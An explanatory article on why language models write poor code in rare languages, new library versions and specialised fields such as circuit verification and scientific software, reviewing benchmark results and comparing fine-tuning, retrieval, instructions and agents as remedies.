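# Domain knowledge gaps in language models for specialised programming, and whether fine-tuning or retrieval closes them

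## What a domain knowledge gap is and how a model can be given new knowledge

A large language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is code, and models now write Python or Java well. They do worse in languages that few people use, with libraries that are new or private, and in engineering fields with their own rules. The domain knowledge gap is the part of this shortfall that comes from not having learned the language, library, rules or local conventions, and it has little to do with reasoning. Researchers have mostly tried to close it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on material from the domain, or by retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the request.

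### Four things a model may lack

In an invented example, a haulage company schedules its drivers with a library called Shiftbook, which nobody outside the company has seen, and writes the schedules in its own small language. A developer asks a model for a function that moves a driver to the next free night shift. The function only has to go through the free shifts in time order and take the first that fits, but the model can still fail in four ways.

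A model may not have learned a language's syntax, in which case it tends to use syntax from languages it has learned. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language released in 2024 for the HarmonyOS operating system. When the models had no help, about 83% of their failed programs contained foreign syntax, such as a Python-style condition without the parentheses that Cangjie requires.

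A model may know a programming language but not a particular library written in it. A library's API is the set of functions it offers programmers, who must get each function's name and arguments right. These can change between versions. For example, Shiftbook might have renamed its `book` function `reserve` last spring and made it require a time zone. In *KOCO-BENCH*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write functions for projects built on recent software frameworks, and traced about a third of one model's failures to functions that do not exist or to wrong arguments.

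Domain knowledge also includes the rules of the field. For example, drivers must rest for a certain number of hours between shifts, and a function that ignores this rule is wrong even if it runs without errors.

The last kind of knowledge is a project's unwritten conventions, which researchers call tacit knowledge. At the haulage company, every shift change must also go to a shared noticeboard, because the payroll program reads from there. Real cases are similar. In *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Peking University group, a model had to write code that sets up a search engine. Other parts of the program relied on the new code entering its language model in a shared directory, but this requirement was not documented anywhere in the project. The model's code ran without an error but failed every test.

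### What the weights hold and what the context holds

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its weights alone. Context is the text the model receives or reads during a task, such as the request, documentation, existing code or an error message.

Information in the prompt can conflict with what a model learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries that were too recent for the 11 models they tested to have learned. They described each change in the prompt and asked for code that used it. About a quarter of the answers did not use the change at all, and some still called the old function. The models were of the GPT-4o-mini generation or older, and newer ones may well follow the prompt more often, but the experiment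 shows that the prompt does not always override what a model has learned.

Why should a subject with little training text leave such weak traces? Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very obscure, and checked every reference against bibliographic databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, this formula fitted the quality of the answers:

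quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much text about it the model was trained on. α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithms, the score depends on proportional increases in P and S rather than absolute ones. On a straight-line approximation, ten times as much literature on a topic raises the score by about 0.08, and in the Llama family of models ten times as many parameters raise it by about 0.22. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation among those 16 models.

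Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores far more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and recalling one brings up interference from the others. In their account, repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. A fact seen only a few times has a signal too weak to stand out. They say that this explanation motivates the formula but that their data do not prove it.

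The same pattern appears in code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, counted how often functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud libraries occur in a large public collection of training code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, wrote a valid call 93.66% of the time for functions that occurred more than 100 times, but only 38.58% of the time for functions that occurred ten times or fewer. The pattern also holds for ordinary questions. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model with no source to consult was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in 51 or more training documents as when it appeared in one to five. Most of the knowledge in a web-scale collection appears in it infrequently, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

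How well a model writes a language depends on more than the amount of code available in it. Models write better Lua than R, although GitHub hosts nearly twice as many R projects, probably because Lua looks more like Python. A model can apply what it learned from a similar language, but Shiftbook's function names resemble nothing it has learned, and a larger model is no more likely to recall a name it never saw.

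### Five ways to supply what is missing

Further pre-training continues the model's original training, using raw code and documentation from the domain. The model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Almost any text will do, which helps when there is little of it. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) gathered 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit, two young programming languages. Developers usually release a base model, which only continues text, and an instruct model, which is trained further to follow requests. Further pre-training can damage an instruct model's ability to follow requests, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it to base models.

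Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good answers. For Shiftbook, these could be old tickets and the functions written to resolve them. Such pairs are scarcer than raw text. Giagnorio and colleagues could use only functions that came with a description, which cut their MoonBit material from 13.7 million tokens to half a million. Both kinds of training often use LoRA, which saves memory and compute by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them.

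Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic form, in which a retriever selects relevant passages from a store of code and documents, and the language model writes code with those passages in its input. For a question about night shifts, the retriever would ideally find the page on `reserve`.

Written instructions are shorter and the same for every task. Somebody who knows the domain decides what a newcomer most needs to know and puts it in every prompt. Cheng and colleagues used a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar, equivalent to a few pages of print. The haulage company's instructions might include the rest rule and, if the writer remembered it, a line about the noticeboard.

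An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can open files, search documentation, run its code, read the error and try again. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models the official Cangjie documentation and a compiler, which checks code and turns it into something a machine can run, and allowed up to 15 rounds per problem. An agent would soon find out that `book` no longer exists, because the program would crash. But forgetting the noticeboard produces no error, so the agent has no reason to go looking.

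Training changes a model's parametric knowledge, while retrieval, instructions and agents change its context. People combine these methods, and it is now common for an agent to load written instructions and search a document store.

### How researchers measure the result

Nearly all the experiments score code by running it on tests, each an input with its correct output, which the researcher writes and keeps from the model. An agent complicates this because it learns by trying. Shen and colleagues therefore gave their agent a set of public tests to work against and judged its final program on a private set, since an agent could otherwise fit its code to the public tests without solving the problem.

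The usual score is the pass rate, or Pass@1, which is the share of tasks for which a single attempt passes every test. A function that passes three tests out of four scores zero, so some studies also report the share of tests passed. On KOCO-BENCH, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 21.2% of the tests and completed 6.1% of the tasks. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. GPT-5 with the Cangjie grammar summary scored 64.0% on short functions by Pass@1 and 96.3% by Pass@10, but the Pass@10 score is useful only to someone who already has tests to pick out a correct attempt.

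An improvement can be reported as a relative gain or in percentage points, the absolute difference between two rates. In *PRAXIS*, an agent's pass rate improved by 19.9% in relative terms when Jiang and colleagues gave it the source code of everything that the answer depended on. The rate rose from 19.1% to about 22.9%, which is less than four points. With the Cangjie summary, GPT-5's score over short functions and longer classes together rose from 4.8% to 50.4%, which is 45.6 points, or 950% in relative terms. A low starting score makes any relative gain look large, so the comparisons that follow use points wherever the figures allow it.

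For compiled languages, researchers also report the compile rate, the share of programs that the compiler accepts, whether or not they are correct. Comparing it with the pass rate helps to show whether a model struggles with the language's syntax or with writing programs that do the right thing. Without help, GPT-5 compiled 5.2% of its Cangjie programs and got 4.8% right, so almost every program that compiled was correct, and the main obstacle was syntax. By contrast, Shen and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned to translate Java into Cangjie produced code that compiled 85.45% of the time and was correct 61.21% of the time, so about a quarter of its output compiled but did the wrong thing.

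A score measures only what its tests check. A Shiftbook function that breaks the rest rule by sending a driver out after four hours' rest will compile, and it will pass unless a test checks that rule.

### Why the cutoff date matters

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so the model cannot have learned about anything released later. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) applies this to Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Version 2.0 came out on 31 March 2025, and models with later cutoffs generally did better on it than models whose data ended before version 1.3 came out in November 2024. However, cutoffs did not explain why the middle of the study's three versions remained difficult.

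A training cutoff later than a library's release does not guarantee that a model knows the library. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) compared functions that had stayed the same across many versions of three Python libraries with functions that had changed. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changed ones, and closeness to the cutoff did not account for the decline towards newer versions. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which mixes code from all versions without marking which is which. They justify testing models without tools by arguing that an agent looks something up only when it recognises that it does not know it. A model that has learned an outdated version of a function may not recognise that it needs to check.

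Training cutoffs also matter when testing ways to teach a model new knowledge. If a benchmark's answers were in the training data, a good score may reflect only memory, and a teaching method will seem to do little because the model already had the knowledge. Careful studies therefore choose material newer than the models. If a developer has not published a cutoff, the model's release date is a safe substitute. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) restricted one test set to functions added or changed since each model's cutoff or release date. This cut the set from 348 tasks to 241, and a main finding about training still held.

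### Telling a knowledge gap from a hard problem

A low score on specialised code could mean that the model lacks domain knowledge, or that the problems are so difficult that it would fail them in any language. The clearest way to tell which is to pose the same problems in a language the model knows well and compare the scores.

Giagnorio and colleagues did this on a large scale. They tested the same 736 programming problems, from three sets, in nine languages ranging from Python and Java to Gleam and MoonBit. They dropped problems too specific to one language to translate. On the hardest set, GPT-4o solved 77.67% of the problems in Python, 0.97% in Gleam and 0.88% in MoonBit. It might well fail the 22% it missed in Python in any language, but the difficulty of the algorithms cannot explain the remaining gap of about 77 points, because the algorithms are the same. Roughly two-thirds of GPT-4o's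 failures in Gleam and MoonBit were violations of basic grammar, compared with typically under a tenth in the better-known languages, which also suggests that the gap comes from the language.

The method's first limit is that the problem must make sense in both languages. Problems for a domain-specific language, one made for a single kind of job, usually don't. For example, Verilog describes electronic circuits, so a model that writes it badly may be weak in Verilog or in circuit design. Cheng and colleagues chose Cangjie partly to avoid this ambiguity.

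Comparing a model's scores on different benchmarks is weak evidence of a knowledge gap, because the benchmarks may also differ in difficulty. Jiang and colleagues compare single-digit pass rates on KOCO-BENCH with scores above 90% on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. The KOCO-BENCH tasks are functions averaging 52 lines inside projects of tens of thousands of lines, so some of the difference must come from difficulty. Jiang and colleagues have better evidence from one group of tasks. Those tasks were evidently within reach of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored zero alone but 62.5% inside the agent Claude Code, with the documentation and a way to run code.

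A private library has no equivalent in a familiar language, so researchers give the model exactly the information it needs and see how much of the failure disappears. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the full specification of every function that a task required. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 35.88% to 44.22% on one of the two libraries tested, which still left more than half the tasks unsolved. In one case, a smaller model called a multiplication function on raw input, even though it was stated in the specification that at least one input must be in the library's own array format, and the function that does the conversion was listed there.

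## How far models fall behind in specialised code

### The same problems in nine languages

The cleanest measurement of the gap is the nine-language comparison by Giagnorio and colleagues. It uses 736 problems, of which 154 come from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP, two sets of short exercises in use since 2021. The other 227 are harder problems from McEval, a benchmark with different problems for each of 40 languages, and the researchers translated them into all nine. They also had to translate the short exercises into Gleam and MoonBit. ChatGPT drafted these translations, but its tests needed major repairs because it lacked knowledge of the languages. The creator of Gleam reviewed 50 of the finished problems and found no serious mistake.

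OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and two open Qwen models with 32 billion parameters attempted every problem ten times in each language. They saw only a description of the task and the function's signature (its name, arguments and types). On average, they solved 79% of the problems in Python and Java, 62% in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit. The table shows the four models' average pass rates on HumanEval and on the hard problems.

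| Language | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 | HumanEval | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 92% | 77% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 84% | 71% |
| R | 981,000 | 63% | 56% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 81% | 63% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 62% | 49% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 74% | 55% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 67% | 36% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 6% | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 10% | 0.9% |

The models' scores do not fall in proportion to the amount of public code. Python has almost a thousand times as many repositories as Racket, yet the models still solve about half as many hard problems in Racket as in Python. Racket has only about eight times as many repositories as Gleam, but the solve rate drops from 36% in Racket to 0.5% in Gleam. The repository counts overstate what the models could have learned about Gleam and MoonBit, because GitHub held only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones in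 March 2024, the latest published cutoff among the four models. These results suggest that a model needs only a modest amount of code to learn a language's grammar, and can do very little without it.

Among the better-known languages, popularity is a poor predictor of how well models score. Scores are higher in Lua than in the more popular R in 11 of the 12 comparisons (four models on three problem sets), and higher in Julia than in R on HumanEval, although Julia has a twelfth as many repositories. Popularity also seems to matter less for stronger models. On the hard problems, o3-mini solved 84% in Haskell and 86% in Java, while Qwen 3 solved 27% and 65%.

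Giagnorio and colleagues sorted the failures into code that breaks the language's grammar and code that parses but crashes or fails a test. Grammar errors made up as much as 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam, an even higher share than GPT-4o's. Among the familiar languages, Java had the highest share of grammar errors, about 30%, probably because it requires so many declarations.

The 9% average overstates how well the models write Gleam and MoonBit. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt contains the MoonBit signature, so the model only has to write `return l * l * l`, which is the same in Java. Given only the description and signature, no model scored above 1.1% on the hard problems in either language. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised o3-mini to about 12% in MoonBit, and training on the languages' own code raised other models further.

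### Newer agents in MoonBit

All four of those models date from 2024 or 2025. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on much larger MoonBit programs. Several of the researchers also helped to design MoonBit. In each of the 22 tasks, the agent had to build a complete piece of software, such as a ZIP decoder or a C parser, from the official standard. Finished programs run from 1,000 to 10,000 lines. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 10.

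This is a long way from 1% on single functions, but several things changed at once. The agents could compile and test their code. They were given a tenth of the tests and could resubmit until the hidden tests passed. The models were newer, and more MoonBit code was available to train them on. The result shows that a strong agent can now write substantial software in a language GPT-4o failed at, although most of the weaker models that Zhang and colleagues tried finished no more than two of the six easiest tasks. How much of a gap remains is unknown, because nobody has set the same 22 tasks in Python. Agents can also work round a language they hardly know, for example by writing a Python program that prints Brainfuck code, as GPT-5.4 did in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026).

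### Circuit design and verification

Chip designers write a circuit's logic as code called RTL (register-transfer level), usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. They also write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit in simulation and checks the outputs.

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CVDP, an NVIDIA benchmark for which about 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, 783 of which passed quality checks. The best model on the code-writing problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of them. It solved 48% of the problems that asked for a circuit from a written description and 53% of the bug-fixing problems, but only 6% of those that asked for the part of a testbench that checks a circuit's outputs. The models often failed to produce even valid testbench code, although testbenches and circuits are written in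 the same language. Pinckney and colleagues suggest that this is because a testbench is a sequence of steps, whereas the code for a circuit (RTL) describes a structure.

Within about a year, agents had closed much of the gap in writing circuits. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.3 solved 100% of four kinds of CVDP problem, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved between 24% and 49% of each kind. The 100% is an upper bound, because the agent could run the benchmark's own evaluator after each edit and keep trying until it passed. *BEHAVE* (2026) gives a fairer measure, because GPT-5.6 Terra worked interactively but submitted only one final answer. It solved 95.7% to 99.4% of the problems on three existing hardware benchmarks and 85.0% on a newer one.

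Some of those passing circuits will be wrong, because the benchmarks' tests are not strict. Mutation testing checks a test by planting bugs in a correct design and counting how many the test catches. *GateTruth* (2026) applied it to published hardware benchmarks, whose tests caught only about 56% of the planted bugs. One reference solution failed its own testbench. *ChipArc* (2026) examined 448 designs by the model Kimi K3 that had passed CVDP's hidden tests. It compared each with the original circuit or, if there was none, with a second passing design for the same task, and turned the faulty ones into new tests.

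Verification, the work of finding such bugs, remains much harder for agents than writing circuits. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, gave agents 95 circuits to verify using the Universal Verification Methodology, or UVM, the industry's standard framework for testbenches. The agent received the specification and a list of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and could run simulations but not read the circuit's code. It had to write a complete testbench, including a reference model, which is a program that predicts the correct output for any input. To succeed, the testbench had to do all of the following:

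- compile and accept the correct circuit;
- catch all ten bugs that human engineers had approved for that task;
- exercise at least 90% of the circuit by each of four measures;
- predict the correct circuit's outputs without a single error.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks (21.05%), and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16.84%. GPT-6 Astra had little trouble with the language, since its testbenches compiled on all 95 tasks and accepted the correct circuit on 90. But they caught all ten bugs on only 55.79% of tasks and met the 90% coverage rule on only 36.84%. Qian and colleagues included a task only if a human expert's testbench compiled and passed 90% on every coverage measure, so an engineer can meet the coverage rule.

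Qian and colleagues then diagnosed 50 failures from an earlier run of the same agent and attributed 70% of them to insufficient testing. One circuit had to accept network packets with a particular type code. The agent tested several wrong codes, but none that differed from the right one only in the last bit, so a faulty circuit that ignored that bit passed. Another 26% of the failures came from errors in the reference model, such as the wrong output for a circuit that has not been reset. An experienced verification engineer would know to test a code that is wrong by one bit, so domain knowledge may still be involved. But that is knowledge of how circuits go wrong, and has little to do with syntax or function names.

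### Scientific software

*AInsteinBench* (2025), from ByteDance and Princeton University, contains 244 tasks from six widely used scientific code bases. They cover quantum chemistry, quantum computing, molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics, relativity simulation and cheminformatics (computing with molecular structures). Most of the bug-fixing tasks come from pull requests, which are code changes that developers proposed and the project's maintainers accepted. Other tasks require the agent to rewrite a working component that was removed from the code. The agent could read and edit the code, run commands and test its work.

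Claude Opus 4.5 solved 44.0% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 42.8%, compared with 7.0% for GPT-4o. Scores varied as widely between fields as between most of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 67.6% of the tasks in Qiskit, the quantum-computing library, 53.7% in molecular dynamics, 38.3% in quantum chemistry and 19.6% in cheminformatics. The researchers attribute the low cheminformatics score to weak spatial reasoning, because many of the tasks depend on the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. Ignorance of the library, RDKit, seems an unlikely cause because it is a standard tool in the field.

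The best models opened or edited the right files in more than 70% of tasks, so finding the place to work was not the main problem either. Their typical errors were small mistakes in the science. In one relativity task, a model built the right structure but mishandled a mathematical limit and left out an absolute value. The simulation became accurate once the researchers corrected two lines. In other cases a fix ran without errors but broke a conservation law, so the number of electrons in a calculation was no longer constant. A program can break rules like this, or like the haulage company's rest rule, without crashing.

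The benchmark provides less evidence about high-performance computing than its subjects suggest. Each task had to run on a few processors in a container, so the researchers left out anything that needed a graphics processor, a long simulation or a large parallel job.

### Languages made for one job

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,045 papers into 18 fields and chose one specialised language for each, including Verilog for circuits, Terraform for configuring servers and OpenQASM 3 for quantum circuits. Seven open models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, wrote programs in these languages without examples or documentation. Each language's own tools accepted 31.4% of the programs on average, but only 11.6% did what the task asked.

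Language accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness and model for 8%. The 77% can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone, because each language had its own tasks and test of correctness, and harder tasks or stricter tests also lower scores. The 8% probably understates the effect of the model, because Zhou and colleagues excluded closed frontier models over cost and reproducibility.

Verilog was among the best languages, at 42.4%, but models did much worse on Verilog-A, a similar-looking language that describes analogue circuits. A model that has learned what Verilog looks like can write plausible Verilog-A without understanding the continuous physics behind it. Every model scored zero on the quantum language OpenQASM 3, mostly because the programs were not valid. Zhou and colleagues note that models may mix in syntax from earlier versions of the language. By contrast, quantum computing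 was the best field for Claude Opus 4.5 in *AInsteinBench*, where the code was mostly Python. The comparison is loose, since one experiment used a stronger model working as an agent, but it suggests that a model can know a field fairly well and still fail to write code in its specialised language.

Robot programmers use behaviour trees to arrange a robot's actions. The trees are written in ordinary XML with little special vocabulary, yet the models got only 0.73% right. The programs were often valid but arranged the steps in the wrong structure.

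Industrial control adds another difficulty because a factory controller runs its program repeatedly, reading sensors and setting outputs on each pass, called a scan. A program can produce correct outputs on the scans a test checks and wrong ones in between. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) therefore checks the outputs after every scan on its 301 tasks, and keeps the reference programs hidden from the model.

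The clearest figures for COBOL, an old mainframe language, come from small models. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) tested two open code models with about seven billion parameters each. On one benchmark, 15% of one model's programs and 10% of the other's compiled, and each model passed the tests on fewer than 1.5% of the tasks. On a harder benchmark, neither produced a valid program. Larger models also struggled, but the scores of these small models are weak evidence of how a frontier model of late 2026 would perform.

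*AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tests stronger models on 100 tasks in a domain-specific language for businesses. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25% of them, given three attempts at each. With two worked examples in the prompt, the share of its programs that compiled rose from 38% to 60%, but the share of tasks it solved fell to 21%. As in verification, code that compiled often did not do what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 solved 20% with the same examples. Claude Opus 4.8 did better as an agent, solving 33% in a single attempt. Models from 2026 still fall far short in this kind of language.

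### Old and new versions of a library

Models often know too little about specialised languages, but with a popular library the problem can be that a model has learned several versions and must pick the right one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems based on changes in 26 libraries, each with a required version and hidden tests. Misra and colleagues chose versions released from 2014 to 2023 so that the training data of most of the models tested would include them. One problem asks for a chart using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with an argument called `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

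The larger commercial models of 2024 and early 2025 mostly solved between 48% and 51% of the problems, with the version named in every prompt. OpenAI's o1 did best, at 51.2%. New features were the hardest kind of change, with success rates between 25% and 50%.

Misra and colleagues then built a store of 536 documentation pages, with one to three relevant pages for each problem, and gave the model the three pages that a search ranked highest. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 58.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.0% to 56.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with documentation, at 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so the experiment probably underestimates what good documentation can do. Giving the model an error message from a simple test helped more, raising GPT-4.1 to 63.4%.

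Cipollone and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, up to GPT-5.5, using 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, models had to fill in a library call missing from a real project's code. Adding the required version to the prompt made no measurable difference in any model family. Most wrong answers were real functions from the same library that did not fit, and a minority were invented.

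Documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but part of that gain may have come from a clearer request. The documentation in this test described what the missing function does, with its name removed. Without it, the model had to guess from the surrounding code what the programmer wanted. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but all three sizes lost accuracy at nearly the same rate as the software versions became more recent. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap between changed and unchanged functions, so newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it.

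### How contamination and difficulty distort the gap

Contamination, meaning that a benchmark's answers were in the model's training data, can make the gap look larger or smaller, depending on which side of the comparison it affects. Python solutions to HumanEval and MBPP have been public for years, while the Gleam and MoonBit versions are new, so some of the 86-point difference between Python and Gleam on HumanEval could come from memorised Python answers. The hard problems provide a partial check because Giagnorio and colleagues gathered them from benchmarks in 40 languages and translated them, so most had no published Python version to memorise. The difference on these problems was still about 76 points, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

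In specialist benchmarks, contamination usually has the opposite effect and makes a model look more competent in the field than it is. Pinckney and colleagues point out that earlier hardware benchmarks drew largely on public repositories. For CVDP, their own engineers wrote the problems from scratch, and NVIDIA keeps the solutions private. As *GateTruth* notes, this prevents outsiders from planting bugs in the reference designs to check how strict the tests are. The scientific tasks in AInsteinBench are more exposed, since many of them are accepted pull requests whose fixes are public. A model trained after a fix appeared may have seen it, so a rising score would be weak evidence of better scientific programming. Even without contamination, scores can rise because more code in a language has become available for training. GitHub had 7 MoonBit repositories before March 2024 and 400 by July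 2025, so a newer model may write better MoonBit simply because it has read more of it.

A benchmark's difficulty can distort the measured gap more than contamination does. GPT-4o solved 63% of the circuit problems in VerilogEval, an older and simpler benchmark, while its successor GPT-4.1 solved 29% of the code-writing problems in CVDP. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be half as good at Verilog, so most of the drop probably comes from harder problems.

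Scores also depend on the size of the task. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) uses 2,590 tasks from 58 ordinary open-source projects in five programming languages. The best methods, which included frontier models and coding agents, got 71.7% of single functions right but only 31.0% of whole repositories. This result is not directly comparable with the 21% on DVBench, but an agent that completes fewer than a third of ordinary repositories would probably fail many verification projects even if it knew everything about chips. The pass mark also has a large effect. If Qian and colleagues had required only that a testbench compile and accept the correct circuit, the same agent would have scored about 95%.

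None of the specialist-field benchmarks includes equally hard tasks from an ordinary field for comparison, so how much the domain contributes to each low score is a matter of judgement. Human scores would help, but Misra and colleagues, for example, did not collect any. A good Python programmer without documentation might also forget which version of Seaborn dropped `bw`.

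## The case for training on the domain's code

People who favour training argue that a model writes fluent code only from what it learned in training. A developer who has worked with Shiftbook for a year does not look up `reserve` each time, and knows which functions go together. They want the model to have the same familiarity, and doubt that a few pages of documentation in the prompt can supply it. Zhang and colleagues found that their models often failed even with full specifications in the prompt, and concluded that a model has to learn to use a library, not just see a description of it.

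The argument is strongest for private code. Future models will probably write better Gleam, because the amount of public Gleam keeps growing, but no outside developer will train a model on the haulage company's scheduling language. Such a company may also refuse to send its code to an outside service, which limits it to models small enough to run on its own machines. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) fine-tuned a model on two proprietary repositories with thousands of files, so that the model would complete code with the repository's own definitions, naming conventions and style, without a prompt from the user. The fine-tuned model did better than both the unmodified model and retrieval with identical information.

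A model might also learn conventions from training that nobody has written down. In the haulage company's code, a call to `reserve` is nearly always followed by a line that updates the noticeboard. A model trained on that code could learn to add the line, even though no document mentions it.

### What each kind of training teaches

Further pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use the same basic procedure. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. A number called the loss measures how far its predictions were from the real text:

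loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that really comes next, p is the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before it, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the position adds 4.6. The training program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

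θ ← θ − η·∇L

In this formula, θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually going over the whole text more than once.

Further pre-training uses whole files of code and documentation. Suppose the haulage company trains a model on its own code. At first, the model may give most of the probability after `shiftbook.` to a reasonable guess such as `assign`. Each time the real text continues with `reserve`, the update makes `reserve` more likely there and the other names less likely. The model trains on every token in the file, so it learns the grammar, the function names, the usual order of calls and the style of the comments all at once. It does not learn how to respond to a request, since the files contain none.

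In supervised fine-tuning, each training example is a request followed by a good answer, and trainers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The model therefore practises turning a description into code, which is what its users will ask it to do.

Neither kind of training checks whether the code works. A function that lets a driver drive again after one hour's rest instead of eleven may differ from the correct function by a single token, so the two have nearly the same loss. Reinforcement learning addresses this by running finished programs and scoring them.

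LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the cheaper form of training, applies its small correction to the large matrices, or grids of numbers, that make up a model. In place of a matrix W, the model uses

W + (α/r)·B·A

If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, then B is 4096 × r and A is r × 4096, so their product has the same shape as W and can be added to it. W contains 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, B and A contain 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the number in W. The number α sets the strength of the correction, because B·A is multiplied by α/r before it is added to W. Giagnorio and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32, which doubles the values in B·A.

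The number r, called the rank, limits what the correction can do. With r = 16, it can change W's output in only 16 independent directions, however long the training lasts. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more numbers. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) used r = 128 on a code model with about a billion parameters and trained 57.4 million numbers, roughly a twentieth of the model. LoRA gave larger gains there than any of the prompting methods, although the models were tiny by current standards.

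Tokenization can be a further obstacle with a private language. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list of strings that are frequent in ordinary text and code. Linder (2025) explains in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* that a common Python word such as `return` is a single token, but the unusual notation of a proprietary language breaks into many fragments, and the model has to learn how they fit together. Linder's thesis grew out of the needs of the telecoms company Ericsson, which has its own programming languages. Linder added new tokens to a model and adjusted them until the model's predictions stayed close to those it had made from the old fragments. This worked better than simpler ways of setting up the new tokens on about 2,000 coding tasks from two existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench and DS-1000. Both use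 Python, so the method still needs to be tested on a language like Ericsson's.

### Four remedies for Gleam and MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues tried to teach models the two languages in which they had scored close to zero on hard problems. They collected code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories, and took only recent code so that it would match the current grammar. To keep the benchmark's answers out of the training data, they deleted every file containing a function with the same name as one in the benchmark. They also searched for shared sequences of eight tokens and inspected each match by hand. They then compared four remedies:

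- **Worked examples.** A search picked the five functions most similar to the task from the collected code, and the researchers put them in the prompt.
- **Retrieved documentation.** GPT-4o-mini planned the steps of the task and wrote a search query for each step. It then summarised the five best passages that each query found in the official documentation.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Two instruct models trained on 13,534 Gleam functions or 2,444 MoonBit functions, each with its description.
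- **Further pre-training.** Two base models trained on whole files and documentation.

Both kinds of training used LoRA and went over the data five times.

Adding worked examples or documentation to the prompt helped substantially on easy exercises but little on hard ones. On the hard Gleam problems, GPT-4o's score rose from about 1% to only 1.23% with examples and 2.16% with documentation. In MoonBit, it reached 8.06% with examples and 6.12% with documentation. Across all models and problem sets, examples did better than documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons and cut grammar errors by 15%, compared with 9% for documentation. Giagnorio and colleagues suspect that models learn an unfamiliar grammar more easily from code than from prose about code.

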